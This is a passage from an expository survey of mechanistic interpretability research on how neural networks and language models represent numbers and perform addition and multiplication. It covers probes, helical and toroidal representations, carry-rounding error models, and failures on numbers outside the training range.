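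The accounts differ over whether the rules form a system. Rules about remainders apply to numbers of any size, if earlier layers have encoded the remainders correctly. A rule for answers in the forties does not apply to answers in the three hundreds, so a model that uses such rules needs a new one for every range.

Tests on small numbers can't always distinguish these rules. Over sums up to 200, a neuron with a period of 200 completes only one wave, so it looks like a neuron tuned to one range. When Feucht and colleagues left only their 28 neurons active in the MLP, most of the additional errors occurred where both numbers were large. They suspect they missed some neurons with long periods, but leaving out neurons that follow range rules would cause the same errors.

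### Shapes inherited from other quantities

Even a clear shape may represent a different quantity from the one a probe was trained to predict. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. If a network arranges such products in a regular shape, a probe for the last digit may find that shape even if the network has no separate representation of the last digit.

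*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a quantity can be decoded, whether its values form a particular shape, whether the shape is specific to that quantity or comes from related ones, and whether the model's output depends on the shape. The paper examines addition and multiplication of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, always at the equals sign before the answer. The quantities include digits, carries, partial products and simple properties such as parity. Each combination of model, operation, layer, quantity and way of preparing the data counts as one case.

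Almost everything was decodable, and 89% of cases passed the first test without any adjustment of the data, but the directions for most pairs of quantities overlapped more than chance would predict. The second test compared six named shapes with a smooth curve with no periodic part. In all 338 cases with strong support for one particular shape, that shape was either a torus, formed from two circles, or a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value. A ribbon with a constant radius is a helix, so this result refines Kantamneni and Tegmark's description rather than overturning it.

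To test whether a quantity owned its shape, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues listed related quantities before the experiments, removed the directions of those quantities from the vectors, and fitted the shapes again. They classed a shape as owned if the evidence for it rose. Of 1,330 cases with a verdict, they classed 253 (19%) as owned and 1,077 (81%) as inherited. They classed none of the shapes for the answer's digits or the carries as owned.

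For the last test, they replaced the part of the vector in a shape's directions with its mean. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 when they did the same to all the directions the probe had found. They counted a shape as used if the replacement shifted the right answer's score more than the same replacement in random directions did, by at least a fixed margin. Owned shapes passed 41% of the time and inherited shapes 42%. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests.

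That low figure does not show that models rarely use geometry. The ownership rule is strict and counts a shape as inherited if the evidence for it weakens even slightly after the removal. The shape for the last digit of a product would be expected to count as inherited anyway, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. A model can still compute with an inherited shape. The researchers also examined only layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28 of Llama, not layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the addition.

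The result shows that a successful probe proves little. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues also analysed only problems with single-token answers that the model got right. Their study therefore describes the shapes that accompany success on small numbers, but not what happens to those shapes when a model fails.

### Curves that carry the computation

Llama does not use the circle of months when it answers questions about months. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does compute with curves when it breaks lines in text of a fixed width. These curves represent the quantities the model has to compare. To track how full a line is, the model has to add up the lengths of the line's tokens.

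Suppose lines hold 80 characters, the current line has 74, and the next word needs 7 including the space. The line has room for only 6 more characters, so the word belongs on the next line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve. Attention heads then twist this curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The model then represents the remaining room and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so that a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

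The researchers checked this account with interventions. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the model's count and so its estimate of where the line ends. This evidence is useful because it shows the mechanism failing on ordinary text input, with no edit to the model's internal vectors.

### A perfect picture from a disordered network

All of these studies look for order, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that researchers too readily assume it exists wherever a network performs well. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured when the network handles one idea by several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled when things that ought to be independent affect each other.

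Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the colour there. Running it on every point therefore shows its entire behaviour, and recording one neuron's activity at every point gives a picture of what that neuron does. One of these networks draws a roughly symmetrical skull. Users of the website Picbreeder evolved it by repeatedly choosing which pictures to breed from, without aiming at a fixed target. The researchers took a second network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull.

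The two networks produced pictures that looked identical but differed greatly inside. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appeared in early layers, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye. The trained network combined irregular patterns to form the skull, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing its weights distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern.

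The network was trained on every point of the picture, so no held-out test inside the picture could have revealed the difference. This matters for arithmetic because a model could likewise add every pair of two-digit numbers correctly while using a separate mechanism for each region of the addition table.

The evidence from language models is much thinner. Kumar, Clune and colleagues report that, in all three trials of each question, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. They conclude that the model used different mechanisms for different objects. However, this is one pair of questions put to a 2020 model, and a single adding mechanism could make the same error if it received the wrong numbers for the animals. They acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in later models.

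The picture experiment is also limited because people chose the evolved networks for producing recognisable images, which may have favoured networks with orderly controls. Ordinary training does not always produce disorder, since it gave the small modular-addition networks a few clean circles.

The 28 neurons in Llama, a later model, allow a more direct test of whether addition is fractured. If it were, one would expect different neurons for months, hours and plain sums, but Feucht and colleagues found the same ones. Llama's accuracy still varied with the wording. It got 81% of the months questions right in the standard wording, 51% when the question was about a birthday, and 19% when it was about a baby's due date. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy for all three wordings, so a shared mechanism for addition can coexist with unreliable steps before or after it.

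### Training networks to be regular

A follow-up by Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), *Are UFOs Real?*, tries to produce orderly representations with ordinary training. They add a second network, which they call a unified factored organiser. It compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers, often just two, and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network trains to minimise

total loss = error on the task + λ × reconstruction error,

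where λ sets the strength of the second term. To keep this total low, the main network must solve its task using activity that is regular enough to compress. The organiser itself learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular parts and stop putting pressure on them.

On a picture of a butterfly, networks with an organiser developed more symmetrical internal patterns, though not from every random starting point. They also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

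Sheppard and colleagues then trained a transformer on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97, one of the original grokking tasks. With weight decay alone, the median run needed 98,000 steps to get 99% of the other half right. The best organiser, which acted on attention, cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, it cut the steps from 1,255,000 to 11,000, although two of its eight runs did not generalise within the time allowed. A version that acted on the MLPs failed in seven of eight runs without weight decay.

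In one control, an organiser with fixed random weights still made generalisation two to three times as fast in some versions. This organiser had learned nothing about regularity, so part of the benefit seems to come from compressing activity into few dimensions. Each step with an organiser also takes more computation, so using one reduces training time by less than it reduces the number of steps.

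The experiment supports the idea that regular representations help a network find a rule sooner. It does not show that the rule works on problems outside the closed table, because all the test problems came from that table. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the method on large language models.

### Beyond the numbers tested

The accounts make different predictions about a sum such as 640 + 275. Llama 3.1 has single tokens for 640, 275 and their sum, 915, but all three are larger than the numbers in Feucht and colleagues' addition prompts. On the period-100 circle, 640 is at 40, 275 is at 75 and their sum is at 15. If the circles extend to these numbers, the model should get the last two digits right. A model that relied on the circles alone would still make errors of whole hundreds, like the echo.

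A helix's linear component can determine the hundreds if its estimate of size is within 50 of the right answer. Near 915 this requires only modest accuracy, but GPT-J may not achieve it because its linear trend breaks at 100. The division of labour that Zhou, Fu and colleagues describe also predicts errors in size but correct remainders.

A collection of narrow rules should fail more irregularly. Rules about the last digit may still work, while rules about size work only in ranges that were common enough in training. The model might do well on answers near 500 and badly on those near 900, with no simple relation between the error and the distance from the tested numbers. If most shapes are inherited, errors should also spread from one representation to the next. The last digit of a product, for example, would be only as reliable as the representation of the digits it comes from.

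On the fractured account, a model could solve one sum and fail another with the same numbers because the objects or the wording differ. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of topics with little data. If they are right, researchers are most likely to find clean circles for small numbers, which dominate ordinary text.

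These predictions don't carry over directly to 13215, which Llama 3.1 splits into more than one token. The model may represent each part on its own circles, but it also has to track which part stands for thousands and pass a carry between them. The 28 neurons and a helix for the numbers up to 99 don't explain how it would do that.

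## How a continuous code yields exact digits, and where it slips

A carry either happens or it doesn't, so a network that adds long numbers needs exact intermediate results as well as an exact answer. The modular-addition networks needed only an exact answer, which they found by scoring every candidate and taking the highest. To compute a carry from a continuous representation, a network has to turn a small difference across a threshold into a large one. It can do this before it combines the columns or after it has added everything up, but doing it afterwards is much more fragile.

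### Rounding first, then logic

In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) studied the early version in very small networks. Each input was a pair of angles. Half of each circle counted as 1 and the other half as 0, and the network had to apply a logical function such as XOR to the two values. The researchers measured how far the network's internal vector moved when an angle changed slightly. In the first layer of a two-layer network, the vector moved a lot near the boundaries between the halves and very little elsewhere, so the layer turned each angle into something close to a truth value. The rest of the network then applied the logic. A network with a single hidden layer did about as well on XOR but mixed the two steps.

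Brandon and colleagues held back a patch of the input surface during training, and whether the networks generalised to it depended on their starting weights. Networks that started with small weights (the "rich" regime, in which training reshapes the features) got the patch right, while those that started with large weights (the "lazy" regime, in which the random starting features mostly survive) did not. If the boundaries are at 0 and 180 degrees, the answer depends only on the sines of the angles, and the rich networks learned to ignore the cosines. The sine of 120 degrees equals the sine of 60 degrees, so a rich network that has learned about 60 treats 120 as the same input. A lazy network keeps a random mixture of sines and cosines, which still distinguishes the two angles. The rich networks generalised by making unseen inputs identical to seen ones, much as normalisation did for visual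 analogies.

### Digit clusters in a language model

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the rounding step in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model reads and writes one digit per token and writes its answer from left to right. Carries move from right to left, so the model has to compute the carry into a column before it has written any of the digits to the right of that column.

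The researchers took the vector at the last of the model's 36 layers, just before the model wrote the fifth digit, and plotted these vectors in two dimensions with a method designed to keep neighbours together. The points formed ten clusters, one for each digit, and each cluster had three parts, for incoming carries of 0, 1 and 2. Points with the same column sum (the sum of the column's three digits, excluding the carry) formed a path from cluster to cluster. For example, if the column sum ends in 1, the answer digit is 1 with no carry, 2 with a carry of 1 and 3 with a carry of 2, so the path runs through those three clusters in that order. Wrong answers lay mostly on the thin stretches between clusters.

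Two-dimensional plots of this kind can show structure that isn't there, so Wen and colleagues also measured distances in the original 2,560-dimensional space. They found the same order along the paths.

### The carry potential

What changes along a path, they propose, is a continuous quantity called the carry potential. It adds up the column sums to the right of the current column, weighted by powers of ten:

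Φ = (sum one column to the right)/10 + (sum two columns to the right)/100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column sums to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. This equals (23 + 92 + 36) / 100. Rounding Φ down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

In their model of the errors, the network has only a noisy estimate of Φ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and rounds that estimate down. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of Φ,

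P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.1, a potential of 1.51 is about five standard deviations from both 1 and 2, and the chance of an error is less than one in a million. A potential of 1.95 is only half a standard deviation below 2, so it crosses into the next carry about 31% of the time. The table gives the formula's values for three noise levels.

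| Potential | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | practically 0 | less than 0.0001% | 4.6% |
| 1.90 | 2.3% | 16% | 34% |
| 1.95 | 16% | 31% | 42% |
| 1.99 | 42% | 46% | 48% |

One failure that Wen and colleagues report shows the effect. For 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, the model answered 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060. The seventh digit from the left should be 8, but the model wrote 9. To the right of that column, 672825, 089834 and 136401 add up to 899060, so the potential was 0.899 and the correct carry was 0. The model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would give. Its answer is within one part in ten million of the correct sum but scores 0 on exact match.

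### Testing the rounding model

Wen and colleagues plotted the model's error rate against the potential and found that errors rose steeply near whole numbers and nearly vanished halfway between them. The formula fitted this curve fairly well with σ at about 0.05 (R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit). About 93% of wrong digits at the fifth position were off by one, as the account requires. The curve describes the inner columns of the sum, and the columns at the two ends behave differently.

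The same pattern appeared in Gemma-3-4B and in the larger Qwen3-8B. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, even the safest potentials produce errors, as the last column of the table shows.

The researchers pushed final-layer vectors along the line between two neighbouring clusters. Two vectors behind wrong answers, with potentials of 1.96 and 2.00, switched to the right digit after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3. Two behind right answers, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, changed digit only after pushes of about 0.5. Pushing a final-layer vector towards the cluster for 5 should produce a 5 whatever the line represents, so the informative result is that the wrong answers changed after smaller pushes. That comparison rests on four examples.

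They also used the account to correct errors. One probe estimated the last digit of the column sum from the final vector, and another estimated the potential. They kept the model's digit if it matched the column sum plus a carry that was possible for any potential within 0.1 of the estimate. Otherwise, they replaced it with the digit computed from the two estimates. Suppose the column sum ends in 8. If the estimated potential is 0.85, only a carry of 0 is possible, so they would replace a 9 with an 8. If the estimate is 0.95, the carry could be 0 or 1, so they would keep either an 8 or a 9.

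This consistency check raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of entirely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. Without the tolerance of 0.1, it overruled too many correct digits, and the share of entirely correct answers fell to 23.2%. The check helped much less on Qwen3-8B, where it raised that share from 56.3% to 57.1%. A probe trained to read the right digit directly reached 64.4% on the same model.

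Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often represents the potential correctly and fails only when converting it into a digit. Their ablation suggests that the errors lie more in the potential itself. In a version of the check without tolerance, replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised digit accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. The model's local column sums are therefore good and its carries are the weak part, though some of the noise in the carries may come from the probe.

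### A discrete rival

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) explains the same kind of error without a continuous quantity. On this account, a model looks only one column to the right. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so whether a carry reaches the hundreds depends on the units. The model doesn't use the units at that point, so it has to guess between 3 and 4. Evidence from Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B supports this account. Probes could hardly read the answer's units digit from the models' vectors when the models were about to write the hundreds digit.

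Baeumel and colleagues calculate that such guessing would give 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, and they measured between 94.6% and 98.0%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs sum to 9, so guessing would give 95% accuracy. Three of their four measurements are above 97%, which suggests that the models have some information from digits further right.

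The two accounts overlap because a tens sum of 9 always puts the potential near 1. But for 250 + 140, where the potential is 0.90, one-column lookahead would give an error half the time, while noise of 0.05 would give one only 2.3% of the time. The failed twelve-digit sum also fits noise better than lookahead, though it is a single case from a different model. The next column there sums to 7 and can receive a carry of at most 2, so one-column lookahead would have ruled out a carry, yet Qwen3-4B made the error.

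### Why long carry chains need so much precision

The rounding formula implies that long carry chains should be very hard. This is an inference from the formula, and Wen and colleagues do not test it. Take a sum of two numbers in which the k columns to the right of the current one all sum to 9, and let Φ′ be the potential that the remaining columns produce. Then

Φ = 9/10 + 9/100 + … + 9/10ᵏ + Φ′/10ᵏ = 1 + (Φ′ − 1)/10ᵏ.

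Φ′ lies between 0 and 2, so Φ is within 10⁻ᵏ of the threshold at 1. Each further 9 moves Φ ten times closer to the threshold, so the noise has to shrink tenfold to keep the error rate the same. In the table, Φ′ is 0.5 for sums without a carry and 1.5 for sums with one, the midpoint of the range in each case.

| Columns summing to 9 | Φ without a carry | Φ with a carry | Largest noise for 1% errors |
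|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.9995 | 1.0005 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.999995 | 1.000005 | 0.000002 |

At the fitted noise of 0.05, two 9s in a row are enough to make the carry wrong 46% of the time, which is close to chance. This hardly shows in tests on random sums, because only 1% of columns have two 9s in a row to their right, and errors from such runs would make only about 0.5% of digits wrong.

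The computer's number format may add to the problem. Wen and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent 0.996 and 1 but nothing in between. A single coordinate therefore could not distinguish 0.999 from 1, though a network can spread a quantity over many coordinates. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* proves that a low-precision transformer of fixed depth can still add two numbers if its size grows with the square of their length. To add many numbers or to multiply, its size must grow faster than any polynomial.

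A network can avoid this problem by passing carries digit by digit and rounding after every column, instead of rounding a single number once. The quantity it rounds is then the column sum plus the incoming carry, divided by 10, which is always a multiple of 0.1. If the threshold is halfway between 0.9 and 1.0, this quantity is always at least 0.05 away from it, however long the chain of carries. Noise of 0.01 would cause an error in fewer than one borderline column in a million.

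Another way around the problem is to round first and apply logic afterwards, as the networks of Brandon and colleagues do. A network could sort each column sum into "10 or more", "exactly 9" or "8 or less". To decide whether a column receives a carry, it could then find the nearest column to the right that doesn't sum to 9 and check whether that column sums to 10 or more. This needs no fine distinctions, but attention has to find the correct column even when it is further away than in any training example.

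Training may also sharpen the rounding. Wen and colleagues examined small transformers that other researchers had trained only on addition. A partly trained model had the same connected paths and error curve as Qwen, while a fully trained model's vectors formed more isolated clusters.

### Products of four-digit numbers

The rounding model has not worked for multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers, and it fit worse than a flat line. Carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, the tens column totals 170, including a carry of 8 from the units, so the potential is 17. Still, 92.7% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits in the tens column had the same parity as the correct digit, against 44% expected by chance. A period-2 circle could explain this, but Bolton and colleagues did not examine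 the network's internals. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one. The parity effect was weaker in a smaller Qwen model and absent in Llama and Gemma.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of small transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The factors and the answer were written units digit first, so carries moved in the same order as the model wrote the digits. Even so, after ordinary training on 80,800 examples, a 2-layer model got about 81% of digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better.

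Multiplication is difficult because a single digit of the answer can depend on many products of digits. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. With two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products, and its column can total as much as 350, including the carry. The network must compute this total to the nearest unit to get the digit right.

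During ordinary training the network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. Changing an early digit of a factor had little effect on its scores for these middle digits, so the network had not connected them to all the factor digits they depend on. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves.

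Two changes to the training got the same small architecture out of it.

| Training | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Factors and answer only | under 1% |
| Intermediate steps written out, then removed bit by bit | 100% |
| Extra target: the running total of each column | 99% |

With implicit chain of thought, the method in the second row, the finished network gives the answer without writing any steps. The third row is better evidence about the cause, because that network was trained without any written steps. It only had to make each column's total, including the carry, readable by a weighted sum. The architecture was therefore capable of multiplying, but training on answers alone failed to find the method.

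The network trained with implicit chain of thought multiplies in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head looks at one digit from each factor and stores the result at an earlier position in the text. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer fetch the stored pairs for that digit's column and the columns to its right. For the third digit from the right, these include the pairs whose places add up to two, counting units as place zero, such as tens with tens and units with hundreds.

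For each stored pair of digits, the attention head outputs α · A + (1 − α) · B, where A and B are the vectors it derives from the two digits and α is the share of its attention given to the first. The possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set obtained by adding every point of one shape to every point of another. This set looks like ten small copies of the digits' arrangement, placed at the corners of a larger copy. Which small copy an output falls in gives one digit, and its position within that copy gives the other. This identifies the pair, but later parts of the network still have to compute the product.

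In the last layer, the ten digits form a prism with a pentagon at each end. Even digits lie on one pentagon and odd digits on the other, with digits that differ by 5, such as 3 and 8, at matching corners. Fourier features of periods 2 and 5 produce this shape in three dimensions. A formula with those periods and period 10 fitted the last layer almost perfectly (median R² of 0.99) and the embeddings less well (0.84). Because the formula has six adjustable terms for only ten digits, it would score about 0.56 on random numbers, so the last-layer result is much more convincing than the one for the embeddings. The ordinarily trained network showed no obvious pattern in its last layer. Bai and colleagues did not test whether altering the prism changes the answers, so the prism may be a result of the network's success rather than its cause.

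Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these distant connections come from the layout, not from multiplication itself. Wei writes the products of all pairs of binary digits into a grid. A network with 321 weights then repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours, moving products into their columns and passing carries one place at a time. After each update, the program rounds every cell to a whole number, which removes any error smaller than one half before the next step. This is how working digit by digit avoids the precision problem. The network also receives the cosine of π times each cell's value, a Fourier feature of period 2 that distinguishes odd values from even ones.

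Wei trained this network on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, and it multiplied every sampled pair correctly at all tested lengths up to 4,096 digits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Much of the success comes from the design, since Wei supplied the grid, the rounding and the correct result of every training step. The network also makes more updates for longer numbers, whereas a transformer uses the same number of layers for every token it writes.

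## How learned arithmetic fails on numbers outside the training range

Wei's network multiplied numbers with 4,096 binary digits after training on numbers with at most 6. Few trained networks generalise nearly this far, and most do badly just outside their training range. Networks have failed on larger values when each number is input as a single quantity, and on longer numbers when each is input as a string of digits, but for different reasons.

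### Numbers as quantities

In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask and colleagues (2018) trained networks to return the number they were given, using numbers between −5 and 5, and then tested them on numbers between −20 and 20. The error was small inside the training range and grew outside it for every non-linear activation function they used.

Their remedy was a unit whose weights tend to settle at −1, 0 or 1, so that it subtracts an input, ignores it or adds it. Each weight is built from two trainable numbers u and v:

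w = tanh(u) · sigmoid(v)

The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, and the sigmoid levels off at 0 and 1. This makes slightly wrong weights, such as 1.0001 instead of 1, less likely to survive training. To multiply, the unit adds logarithms. A trainable gate g between 0 and 1 chooses between the two operations:

output = g · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + (1 − g) · exp(w₁ log(|x₁| + ε) + w₂ log(|x₂| + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the unit from taking the logarithm of zero. When both weights are 1, the unit adds if g = 1 and multiplies if g = 0, and this holds for positive numbers of any size.

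Madsen and Johansen (2020) found in *Neural Arithmetic Units* that training often failed to reach those settings, and the formula suggests why. The absolute values discard signs, so −3 × 4 comes out as 12. A weight of −1 in the multiplying branch divides by its input, so an input near zero produces a huge output and a huge correction to the weights. Madsen and Johansen instead multiplied terms of the form wx + 1 − w. A weight of 1 includes x in the product, and a weight of 0 makes the term 1, leaving the product unchanged. Their units trained more reliably and kept the signs, but someone had to decide beforehand which layers add and which multiply.

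Language models mostly avoid this problem because they receive numbers as tokens rather than as quantities. An exception is xVal, which represents every number as the same vector multiplied by the number's value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey with some new tests, describes xVal as highly effective for scientific data but poorly suited to tasks that need exact digits.

### Numbers as strings

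In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton and colleagues (2019) gave networks school mathematics questions as plain text. Their best network, a transformer, got 76% of new questions right when they resembled the training questions, and 50% when they differed in ways such as having larger numbers or more numbers to add. Because the 50% combines several kinds of change, a smaller test in the same paper is easier to interpret. When asked to add a row of 1s, the networks were right for up to six 1s but answered 6 for seven 1s.

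In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) showed that how well a transformer learns addition depends heavily on how the numbers are written. Their model failed to learn five-digit addition from ordinary word-piece tokens. When they labelled each digit with its place, writing 32 as "3 10e1 2", it learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits. But no model size or amount of training produced a rule that worked regardless of length. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried explicit position markers, finer computation steps and programs that the model could call, but none completely solved addition. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of symbols grew, and also as more symbols were repeated. Repeated symbols are harder because only their positions distinguish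 them, as with the four digits of 4444.

Since these studies, tokenisers have started to split numbers into regular groups, and frontier models that write out their reasoning can now add hundred-digit numbers. Length remained a problem for longer when models answered without written steps. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, on their Number Cookbook benchmark, asking only for answers. The table gives its approximate exact-match accuracy by the length of the longer number.

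| Digits | Whole numbers | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 5–8 | 80% | 60% |
| 9–14 | 40% | 15% |
| 15–20 | 15% | under 5% |

Some decline is unavoidable because longer sums offer more chances for error. But if GPT-4o made errors at a constant rate per digit, its score of 80% in the second row would imply about 67% in the third and 55% in the last. Its actual scores for whole numbers are far lower, so the error rate per digit must have risen with length. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's sums had about the right number of digits, but the share of correct digits fell sharply as the numbers grew.

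When the models had to pick the larger of two decimals, their main difficulty, unlike in addition, was producing an answer of the right length. On the longest inputs, their answers were typically 30 to 60 digits too long or too short. About 60% of digits were still correct, even with missing digits counted as errors. Exact match alone would not distinguish these failures from the errors in addition.

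To control the training range, Yang and colleagues also trained 0.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on numbers of one to eight digits. They compared one-, two- and three-digit tokens on whole-number addition, decimal addition and multiplication. One-digit tokens gave the best exact-match scores on the training lengths and much higher scores than the others on longer numbers. They also gave higher digit accuracy and more accurate answer lengths.

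### A model that has seen every digit rule

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) trains a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums cover all 200 possible cases for a single column, which rules out unlearned digit rules as the reason for failure on longer numbers. The model reads single characters, and zeros pad every number to a fixed width, as in 49+07=056.

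This coverage also makes an ordinary held-out test nearly useless. Shintani hid a random fifth of the sums and wrote a simple program that looks up digit rules in the rest. The program got all the hidden sums right, but when Shintani instead hid the sums with long chains of carries, it got none right.

The trained model got 92% of the two-digit sums right. Shintani then wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero on each number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, and accuracy fell to 0.08%.

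The model in this test learns a separate code for each position in the string, which explains much of the collapse. In training, the fourth character is always the tens digit of the second number, but in the longer layout it is the plus sign. The longer string also has twelve characters instead of nine, so its last three digits are in positions where the model never saw a digit. This is another form of Marcus's untrained input unit. Position codes can't fully explain the collapse, though, because simplified versions of several designs meant to handle place value better also scored practically zero.

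Shintani describes four stages of failure and repairs each by adding training examples aimed at it.

| What goes wrong | Examples added | Change in exact match |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses track of the places | The two-digit sums in three-digit layout | 0.0008 to 0.443 on those sums |
| It uses the hundreds digit to mark a carry | Examples in which the two differ | at most 0.007 to 0.025–0.045 on true three-digit sums |
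| It attaches wrong lower digits to correct upper ones | Lower digits taught together with correct upper ones | 0.42–0.50 to 0.72–0.75 on the same kinds of sum |
| It gets the tens digit wrong | Examples that correct it in both directions | 0.664 to 0.822 on sums that carry into the thousands |

A rule that fits the training data would produce the mistake in the hundreds digit. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 otherwise, so writing the carry is always correct. For 241 + 320, the same rule gives 0 instead of 5. Shintani measured how much higher the model scored the carry digit than the correct digit. Training on the targeted examples made the correct digit score higher, but an equal amount of extra training on familiar sums did not.

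After this repair, a model often got the upper digits right and the lower ones wrong. On sums without a carry into the hundreds, the top two digits of the answer were right 69% of the time, but both lower digits were also right in only 5% of those cases. Extra practice on the upper digits alone barely helped, and practice on the lower digits alone helped somewhat. Teaching the lower digits in the context of correct upper ones helped most in both sizes of model that Shintani tried.

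By then, when the upper digits were correct, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column did not carry and too high when it did. The last repair reduced both tendencies. On the hardest sums, it beat a control with other added data in nine of ten runs and raised accuracy from 0.664 to 0.822.

These models are tiny compared with GPT-J, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates. The smaller has one layer and vectors of 16 coordinates, and the larger has two layers and vectors of 32. The smaller one had not fully learned even its training sums, so some of its errors may come from lack of capacity. The evidence for a fixed sequence of stages is also weaker than it appears from the table. Exact match was at most 0.045 after the carry repair, but the controls in the next experiment started at 0.31 or more because the experiments used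 different starting models and training data. The order of the stages therefore partly reflects the order in which Shintani applied the repairs.

The repairs do not show generalisation from two-digit sums either. The score of 0.443 comes from sums that the repaired model had seen in the same layout, and the later repairs added material that is not in the two-digit table. The experiment does show that learning every digit rule is not enough for adding longer numbers, and that a single exact-match score can hide several distinct faults.

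### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers cannot change the training range of large models, but they can alter familiar problems. Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested leading models on sums of two integers of up to about 20 digits. The models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% in ordinary notation, but none scored above 7.5% when the researchers replaced the digits with other symbols, such as y for 7. Accuracy also did not fall steadily as the number of digits grew, and some models gave different answers to a + b and b + a. The symbol test shows that the models' skill is tied to familiar digits, but low scores do not prove that they lack the rule for addition, because the test also requires them to translate every symbol.

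In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They told the models to write only the answer, though this does not rule out hidden reasoning. Every model that could not run code fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

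Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, in which the model shifts one number by a place or more, so 17 + 26 might come out as 196, the sum of 170 and 26. The other is a wrong carry where the next column sums to 9 or 10, which is where noisy carries would also be expected to fail. Claude made mostly carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini made mostly misalignment errors.

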